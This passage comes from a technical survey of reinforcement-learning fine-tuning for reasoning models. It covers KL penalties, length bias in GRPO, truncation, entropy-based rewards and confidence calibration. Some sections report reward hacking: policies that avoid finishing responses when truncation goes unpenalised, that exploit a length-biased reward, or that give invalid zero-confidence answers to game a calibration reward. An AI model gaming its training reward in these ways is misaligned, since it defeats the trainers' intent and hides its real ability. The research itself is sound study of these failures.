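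The experiments used a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually produced only one path for each, and its accuracy on new pairs declined. With a penalty, it kept producing many paths but was less accurate on the training pairs. Stronger penalties preserved more paths and lowered training accuracy further. All the models started from the same checkpoint, so the experiments tested the strength of the penalty but not the quality of the starting model.

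The theory also doesn't explain why NVIDIA and Skywork disagree. With λ = 0.1, the weak model in the example already chooses a good step more than 99.9% of the time, and the real coefficients were at least a hundred times smaller. At such values, the quality of the starting model should hardly affect final accuracy. It could still affect how quickly training reaches that accuracy, which the formula doesn't cover.

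The training evidence is mostly against NVIDIA's explanation. Skywork started from the 7B model of the same R1-distilled family, which already wrote long solutions, and found the penalty harmful. In the code experiment by Shah and colleagues, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model also did best without a KL penalty. Differences in penalty strength and the age of the reference model seem more likely to explain the conflicting results. A direct test would be to train a pretrained model and a distilled one with the same β and reset schedule.

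A stronger reason to keep a penalty may be an unreliable checker. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Their key quantity is

$$J=\text{share of right answers accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

Without a penalty, training moves towards perfect accuracy when *J* is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect checker, and towards zero accuracy when *J* is negative. An experiment confirmed this decline by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with a checker that accepted 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from about 13% to 0.2%.

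In the equations of Rad and colleagues, any KL penalty creates a stable point between all-correct and all-wrong answers. The penalty preserves some correct answers when the checker is misleading, but it lowers accuracy when the checker is good because some wrong answers survive too. Rad and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to zero in their experiments, so they have not tested this result on a language model. Protection against a misleading checker is less useful in exact-answer mathematics, where checkers are fairly reliable, than in programming, where tests can miss errors.

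Evidence for the penalty's other possible benefits is limited. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of the experiments described earlier. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' sweep, models trained with stronger penalties kept more variety in their solutions but solved fewer problems.

### What large open models do

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the KL term in its objective but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes models of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, trains a separate specialist for each subject with GRPO and settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, so it probably varies the penalty too.

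The larger change is in the final stage, where DeepSeek combines the subjects. V3.2 used reinforcement learning for this stage. V4 instead uses on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and learns to match the next-token probabilities of teacher models. The usual objective is also a KL divergence, with the teachers in place of the reference model. Minimising it moves the model towards skills it should acquire, whereas a KL penalty keeps the model near where it started. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and attributes essentially all its gains to better training tasks and environments.

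MiniMax's CISPO objective, which the company kept for its M2 models, contains no KL term. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, the library they used for asynchronous training, also appears to have removed its option for a KL term in the loss.

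## Why responses grow longer or shorter

Many researchers, including those at DeepSeek, saw the steady growth of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Such growth has two main explanations. Extra tokens can earn more reward by letting the model check its steps or try another method, so that it solves more problems. But the way the loss averages over tokens can also favour length, whether or not the extra text helps.

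Some evidence suggests that longer responses contain useful extra reasoning. *DAPO* reports almost no checking or backtracking early in its training of Qwen2.5-32B and clear examples later. But R1-Zero probably did not learn this behaviour from scratch. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found that some responses already contained phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* also reports that most reflections in base models do not lead to correct answers. Models may reflect more on problems they find hard, so these comparisons don't show that reflection is useless.

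### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so each token in a longer response gets less weight. The table shows the weight per token for responses of two lengths.

| Response | Advantage | Per token, 1,000 tokens | Per token, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.001 | −0.00025 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token of the short one. The penalty also applies to the token that ends each response, so the update discourages stopping after 1,000 tokens more strongly than stopping after 4,000. Among correct answers, the shorter one gets stronger reinforcement per token. The bias therefore makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

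*RL in Name Only* (2025) derives the same bias and reports that a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether the bias also explains the difference in accuracy between training only on correct responses and training only on wrong ones. The difference remained after a correction for length, so the bias did not cause it.

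The bias's effect on overall length is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. The effect is larger in GSPO, where high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them. Even in GRPO, however, correct responses could get shorter while wrong ones get longer, leaving the average stable.

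Liu and colleagues also found the bias in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, all of which divided by response length even though the published PPO formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length. Growing responses in PPO experiments are therefore not independent evidence that better reasoning makes responses longer.

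### Dr. GRPO and token-level averaging

Writing ℓ<sub>*i,t*</sub> for the clipped term of token *t* in response *i*, the original average and the two best-known corrections are

$$\text{GRPO: }\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: }\frac{1}{GC}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\qquad \text{DAPO: }\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

where *C* is a constant, such as the maximum response length. Both corrections give the tokens of the 1,000-token and 4,000-token wrong answers the same penalty. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never solves.

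Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems, starting from the pretrained model. At first, length rose with reward under both methods. As reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks without reducing accuracy. The averaging rule therefore seems to explain the later growth better than the early growth. However, the two methods differ in both averaging and advantage scaling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

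In *DAPO*'s run, token-level averaging kept entropy and response length from rising together as much. Per-response averaging had penalised bad text in very long responses too weakly and limited how much the model learned from good long solutions. The change improved accuracy only slightly, but *DAPO* kept it because it made training more stable.

Token-level averaging also has a drawback, because it gives longer answers more total weight. If a group contains four correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and four wrong answers of 4,000 tokens each, the wrong answers contain 80% of the tokens, so penalties get four times as much total weight as rewards. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this sign-length coupling. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance even though it follows the correct gradient of expected reward, so the imbalance is a stability problem, not a mistake in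 the objective.

Their alternative averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each. In the example, rewards and penalties then have equal weight, and all tokens in wrong answers still count equally. They trained two models for 500 steps with *DAPO*'s other settings and measured average accuracy over six mathematics and programming benchmarks at the last step:

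| Model | Training problems | Per-response | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Per-response averaging did better than token-level averaging in three of the four settings, so removing the length bias does not reliably improve accuracy. In every setting, the best accuracy reached during training differed by less than 1.4 points between the three rules. According to Huang, Zeng and colleagues, token-level averaging works better when response lengths vary widely and worse when wrong answers are much longer or shorter than correct ones.

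### Truncated responses

Trainers also influence length by limiting the number of tokens in a response. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer, so the checker normally marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished.

*DAPO* treats these penalties as noise. Its first remedy, overlong filtering, removes truncated responses from the loss, which made training more stable and more accurate. It also adds a graded penalty to the reward, so that the policy gets a warning before it reaches the limit:

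$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}-L}{L_{\text{buffer}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}<L\le L_{\max}\\[8pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

*L* is the response length. *DAPO* sets the maximum to 20,480 tokens and the buffer to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer and gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct response of 20,480 tokens gets 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

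He and colleagues, by contrast, kept the full penalty on truncated responses when training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. The first stage limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, which truncated roughly 40% of them at first. By the end of the stage, the average response length on AIME 2024, measured with a 32,000-token limit, had fallen from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens, and accuracy was about the same as before training.

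Overall training accuracy rose during this stage, but accuracy on untruncated responses dropped sharply in the first 100 steps. He and colleagues explain this by splitting accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{share of responses that finish}\times\text{accuracy of finished responses}$$

The policy can earn more reward by finishing its responses more often or by making the finished ones more accurate, and finishing more often was easier at first. After about 100 steps, the accuracy of finished responses began to recover slightly.

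The second factor, accuracy among finished responses, can fall without any response getting worse. Suppose 60 of 100 responses finish and 42 of those are correct. Training then lets another 30 finish, mostly on harder problems, and 12 of these are correct. Overall accuracy rises from 42% to 54%, but accuracy among finished responses falls from 70% to 60% (54 of 90). Rushed reasoning could also have contributed to the drop in Skywork's run.

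He and colleagues then tested whether ignoring truncated responses would help, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the same limit:

| Treatment of truncated responses | Share truncated | Overall training accuracy | Accuracy of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise as wrong | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Count in the group average, then ignore | Fell more slowly | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
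| Leave out completely | Rose | Fell | Rose |

Leaving out truncated responses completely gives the policy an incentive not to finish, because a wrong answer given in time is penalized and an unfinished response is not. He et al. consider the result a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way the trainer did not intend. All three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, so ignoring truncated responses brought no lasting benefit.

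*DAPO*'s good results with filtering do not necessarily contradict this. *DAPO* started from a pretrained model and used a much higher length limit, so truncation was probably less common at the start, and its graded penalty makes responses less likely to reach the limit. Filtering seems riskier when the starting model already writes solutions that are too long for the limit.

### Staged length limits

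Skywork's low initial limit was the first stage of a schedule, inspired by the earlier model DeepScaleR, in which the limit rises once accuracy levels off. Before each new stage, He and colleagues also removed problems that the model had solved every time in the previous one.

In a comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one run allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens throughout, while the other allowed 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 afterwards. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run needed about 500 steps at the higher limit to catch up, but it saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps because its early responses were shorter.

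A fall in response length followed by a rise can be a normal effect of a schedule that starts with a low length limit and later raises it. In Skywork's runs, length and accuracy both started rising as soon as the limit increased. NVIDIA's 1.5B model also adapted quickly when NVIDIA doubled its limit. These results are evidence against the main worry about starting with a low limit, which is that the policy might lose the ability to reason at length.

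### How entropy and length interact

Length and token entropy often rise together. *PEAR* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) compared several reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that models with higher average token entropy wrote longer responses. Entropy was much higher in the reasoning than in the final answer.

An uncertain policy plausibly writes longer responses because its reasoning takes more detours. But hard problems raise both uncertainty and length, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

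Interventions in both directions give better evidence. When Cui and colleagues used KL-Cov to preserve entropy, responses kept getting longer. An entropy bonus on whole responses, such as the one by Fu and colleagues, rewards length more directly.

PEAR works in the other direction by penalising entropy in the reasoning. A correct response earns

$$R=s-\max\big(0,\ \bar H_{\text{reasoning}}-\alpha\,\bar H_{\text{answer}}\big)$$

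where *s* is the basic reward for a correct answer, at most 1, and the two *H̄* terms are average token entropies. With *s* = 1 and α = 1, a correct response with 0.4 nats in the reasoning and 0.1 in the answer earns 0.7. Another correct response with 0.25 nats in the reasoning earns 0.85, so GRPO favours it. Wrong responses get a small fixed reward, whatever their entropy.

Huang, Lu and Zhang trained three models on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy and response length over four mathematics benchmarks.

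| Model | Before training | GRPO | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4%, 4,853 tokens | 66.4%, 4,341 tokens | 64.6%, 3,016 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1%, 8,614 tokens | 83.1%, 7,596 tokens | 80.5%, 3,498 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0%, 7,751 tokens | 84.4%, 7,113 tokens | 83.1%, 3,476 tokens |

PEAR shortened responses by 38% to 59%. Its accuracy was less than one point below that of the untrained models, but 1.3 to 2.6 points below that of GRPO on the same problems. Entropy fell in the reasoning and rose slightly in the final answer, as the formula encourages. With α = 0, the policy could gain only by reducing entropy in the reasoning, and accuracy fell.

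In a later test, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, found that PEAR lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 78.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 82.0% to 77.2% on Qwen3-8B. The 4B model solved 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with PEAR, down from 17. Accuracy rose slightly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 79.2% to 80.0%. *ERR+* proposes a competing method, but its results suggest that the accuracy loss from PEAR isn't small in every set-up.

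Huang, Lu and Zhang also deleted the most uncertain tokens from finished reasoning by Qwen3-4B and had the model answer from what remained, to show that much of the uncertainty is unnecessary. Accuracy held up when they kept 60% or 80% of the tokens, but fell sharply at 40% or less. This is weak evidence for penalising entropy during training. The remaining text still includes what the model wrote after each uncertain choice, so the test doesn't show that the model could have written that text without making the choice.

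### Rewarding drops in entropy

ERR+ tries to shorten reasoning without penalising uncertainty itself. It builds on the observation that entropy falls more often and more sharply in correct responses than in wrong ones. Training has two phases. In the first, a correct response earns a bonus based on

$$\text{ERR}=\frac{1}{\ln(T+1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max(H_{t-1}-H_t-0.01,\ 0)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the reasoning and *H<sub>t</sub>* is the entropy at token *t*. The reward is 1 + 0.3 × ERR, up to a maximum of 1.5.

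The second phase replaces this bonus with a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. A correct response one standard deviation longer than the group average earns about 0.86, and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns about 1.14. Wrong responses lose reward for being long but gain nothing for being short. Comparing responses only within a group avoids penalising responses to hard problems just because those problems need longer solutions.

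Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the same school problems as PEAR and tested it on five benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 6,818 |
| GRPO | 64.2% | 7,240 |
| Entropy phase only | 66.8% | 6,625 |
| Length phase only | 62.9% | 5,465 |
| Both rewards at once | 62.6% | 6,459 |
| Entropy phase, then length phase | 68.4% | 5,450 |

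The last row is the best of four runs. The four runs averaged 66.1% accuracy with responses of 5,794 tokens, about three points more accurate and 15% shorter than the untrained model's responses. The entropy phase alone scored 66.8%, so the length phase clearly saves tokens but may not improve accuracy. On three other models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ERR+ scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher than GRPO, with responses 9% to 18% shorter.

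It is less certain that resolving uncertainty causes the gains. The formula sums the falls in entropy and ignores the rises, so a response whose entropy swings up and down can score as well as one that settles on an answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues looked for artificial swings on GSM8K and found that total rises and total falls stayed about equal. But the two totals can differ only by the gap between the first and last entropy values, so they must be nearly equal in any long response, whether or not it has artificial swings. Entropy changed direction 1,013 times per response under GRPO and 610 times under ERR+, but responses also shrank from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens, so the rate per token was about the same (0.44 under GRPO and 0.46 under ERR+).

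The size of the bonus is also puzzling. After the entropy phase, the drops added up to about 281 per response, in responses averaging 1,612 tokens. The formula then gives an ERR of about 38 and a bonus of 11, far above the maximum of 0.5. Nearly every correct response would get the same reward, so training would not encourage larger drops. Either the training software scaled the bonus differently or something else caused much of the improvement.

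### What length reveals about reasoning

A model's longer responses are usually less accurate than its shorter ones, partly because hard problems need longer solutions. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) analyses 16,384 responses and finds that 92% of the shortest tenth were correct, compared with 14% of those that reached the length limit.

The same paper shows that training can easily change response length without improving reasoning. Its reward was a continuous score biased toward short responses, even among equally correct answers to the same problem. Without a correction for this bias, training shortened responses by 35%. With progressively stronger corrections, length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%. The policy was exploiting the reward both when responses got shorter and when they got longer, so neither change indicated greater correctness.

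Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three models with different length penalties. Accuracy typically rose with average response length to an intermediate peak, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The peak was less clear for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

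Nohara and colleagues found that the share of problems whose most common answer was correct still kept rising with response length, a benefit that average accuracy does not show. Suppose a policy with short responses solves one problem 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. Its average accuracy is 60%, but its most common answer is right on only the first problem. A policy with longer responses might solve them 60% and 55% of the time. Its average accuracy is lower, at 57.5%, but its most common answer is right on both.

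The model versions that wrote the longest responses gave more varied answers, but their most common answer was correct more often. Very long reasoning may therefore be worth the extra computation when a user can take a majority vote over several samples, but not when the user needs a single answer. Truncation could explain some of the variation, because an unfinished response cannot match the most common answer.

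The value of extra tokens also varies within a response. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, examined one solution that used "Wait" several times. The "Wait" at token 54 introduced a check that caught a misreading of the problem, but the one at token 1,273 reopened a step the model had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. Counting such words is therefore a poor way to measure reasoning quality.

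Zeng and colleagues used the model's confidence in each token to decide which parts of a response to keep and which to discourage. Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this shortened responses by 46% to 76%, while average accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +6.4 points. The largest gain was on an 8B Qwen model, from 61.9% to 68.3%. Their tests limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and before training this model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME problems. It must often have reached the limit, so some of the improvement probably came from finishing within it.

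## Overconfidence after training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Users need calibrated confidence to decide which answers to check. As entropy falls, a model becomes more certain of its tokens, but not necessarily overconfident, because its accuracy usually rises too.

### Three kinds of confidence

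Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to get a confidence figure from a language model:

- Token-based confidence uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, for example their product.
- Consistency-based confidence is the share of sampled responses that agree. If seven of ten responses give the answer 42, confidence in 42 is 70%.
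- Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes after its answer.

Response probability, agreement between sampled answers, and stated confidence can differ widely on the same question. Suppose a policy always reaches the same answer but words its argument in a million equally likely ways. Each response has a probability of one in a million, while agreement is 100%. The model might still write "60%" at the end, because it generates its stated confidence like any other text.

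### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *q* in an answer and the outcome *c*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

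$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(q_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Here is an example with ten answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, and the Brier score is 2.90 / 10 = 0.29.

If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE would improve to zero and its Brier score to 0.25, but its confidence would no longer help tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.60 for the answers in the table and would be 0.50, no better than chance, if they all had the same confidence.

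ECE can also improve just because accuracy does. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of 0.4 at 60% accuracy and 0.2 at 80%. For this reason, Ma and colleagues add positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In this example, though, PCE falls by the same amount as ECE.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being correct.

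When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, GRPO discourages abstaining. An abstention gets a negative advantage if any other response in its group is correct and zero advantage otherwise, so training never reinforces it. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward either, so writing "100%" after a guess carries no penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) measured models' verbalised confidence before and after training with this kind of reward. They used mathematics problems (Big-Math) and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that models would often have reason to be unsure.

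| Model | Training data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |

All the models were badly overconfident before training. In the first three rows, ECE on the training task fell because accuracy rose. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, the same as a model that is always 100% confident. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the same high confidence happened to be close to its accuracy of about 90%, so the model looked well calibrated.

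Calibration on other tasks got worse for Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed for the other two models. RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward therefore does not always create overconfidence, but it did not correct existing overconfidence.

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. They define token-based confidence as the product of all token probabilities. Under that definition, a 1,000-token response would need an average token probability of 0.99998 to reach 0.98, so the reported figures are more likely per-token averages or verbalised confidence.

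Some researchers argue that overconfidence is built into the objective because, without an entropy term, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. But d'Aliberti and colleagues pointed out that a mixture of correct responses would receive just as much reward.

### Token probabilities of right and wrong responses

Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, probabilities were higher for both kinds of response, and the gap between them was narrower.

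They then varied the coefficient of an entropy bonus. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, raised the probabilities further and narrowed the gap more. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 had the opposite effect, and the effect was stronger at 0.002. The four trained models ranked in the same order by overconfidence as by entropy collapse.

This is evidence of an association in one model. The coefficient changes the whole training objective, so the runs don't isolate entropy as the cause. Other model families may also behave differently.

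Much of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. The average log-probability of all sampled tokens is minus the average token entropy, so it was about −0.018 when GRPO finished at an entropy of 0.018 nats. If half the responses are wrong and all have the same length, wrong responses cannot average below −0.036, because correct ones cannot average above zero. Entropy collapse therefore reduces the largest possible gap between correct and wrong responses from 0.73 nats, at the initial entropy of 0.366, to 0.036 nats.

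Log-probability can separate correct from wrong responses well even when the gap between their averages is narrow. If every correct response averaged −0.01 per token and every wrong one −0.03, the separation would be perfect. The gap also doesn't show whether answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, because probability per token is not an estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. Measuring calibration would require converting the log-probabilities into such an estimate and calculating expected calibration error (ECE).

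### Dividing by the standard deviation

A model can become overconfident even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes. The reward for a prediction *q* was ln *q* if the event happened and ln(1 − *q*) if it did not. On average, this reward is highest when *q* is the true probability.

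The first experiment used 20 categories of invented questions, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that chose one of 99 predictions. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using data from real CRISPR experiments. The experiments compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

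| Method | ECE, invented data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with GRPO predicted 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy barely differed between methods because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

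To see why the division matters, suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the responses in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.9. The same outcome applies to every response in the group.

| Advantage of predicting 0.9 | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

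Without division by the standard deviation, the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, and the policy moves away from 0.9. The division makes the loss and the gain equally large. The more extreme prediction then scores better whenever the more likely outcome occurs, which is most of the time, so the policy keeps moving towards certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec derived the same bias for large groups. Once predictions concentrate above 0.5, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. They calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score but did not train a model with it. Results on the synthetic data were nearly identical with and without clipping, so clipping was not responsible.

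The division is not the main reason for overconfidence in ordinary RLVR, where the reward doesn't depend on a predicted probability. Damani and colleagues describe removing the division from their version of GRPO, and their models trained with right-or-wrong rewards were still overconfident.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q*, and earns

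$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average with an honest confidence of 10%, but −0.8 with a confidence of 100%. Guessing is still slightly better than abstaining, but only if the model admits its doubt. And because *p*² rises with *p*, the model always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

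Not every calibration reward has this property. With the logarithmic reward from the previous experiment in place of the Brier term, an answer that has a 10% chance of being correct, given with 10% confidence, earns −0.225 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is better than an honest attempt unless the chance of success is above about 65%. When a model was trained with this reward to predict random draws, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic reward did not collapse and had an accuracy of 59.5%.

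RLCR greatly improved calibration at little cost in accuracy on the training task:

| Model and training data | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE on other tasks, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.17 |

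The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the conventionally trained Qwen2.5-7B to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09 with less than half the tokens of full RLCR. Giving a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining resulted in an ECE of 0.31, because this reward teaches the model only whether its chance of success is above 50%. A separate classifier trained to judge the answers had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, nearly as good as RLCR, and 0.24 on other tasks, slightly worse than RLCR, but it requires a second large model.

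An ECE of about 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. RLCR models also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### Tests and alternatives from 2026

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, RLCR and another calibration method both lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but left it noticeably less accurate than GRPO did. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions. The policy can lower its average confidence by sampling fewer confident responses, but this also lowers its accuracy.

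This is consistent with the theory behind RLCR, which describes the best possible policy, not how training reaches it. A model that verbalises its confidence could also lower the stated number without changing its answer. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If all eight responses in a group are correct, one with 10% confidence and seven with 90%, the first earns 0.19 under RLCR and the others earn 0.99 each. The update then discourages the low-confidence response's correct reasoning along with its poor confidence estimate.

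Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. It compares confidence with the accuracy of the whole group of responses to a question, which is a less noisy target than the correctness of a single response. But group accuracy is the same for every response in the group, so it cannot train the model to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. DCPO therefore also uses each response's own correctness.

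DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128 across five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy matched GRPO's and was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. The RLCR result comes from the paper on DCPO, a competing method, but separating the two rewards is a sensible response to a real weakness.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) reports that even after training with RLCR or DCPO, models use only a few confidence values and give the same ones to right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) argues that a narrow range of values at the start of training limits exploration. For example, if all eight responses state 95% confidence, their rewards differ only by correctness, so the update contains no comparison between confidence levels.

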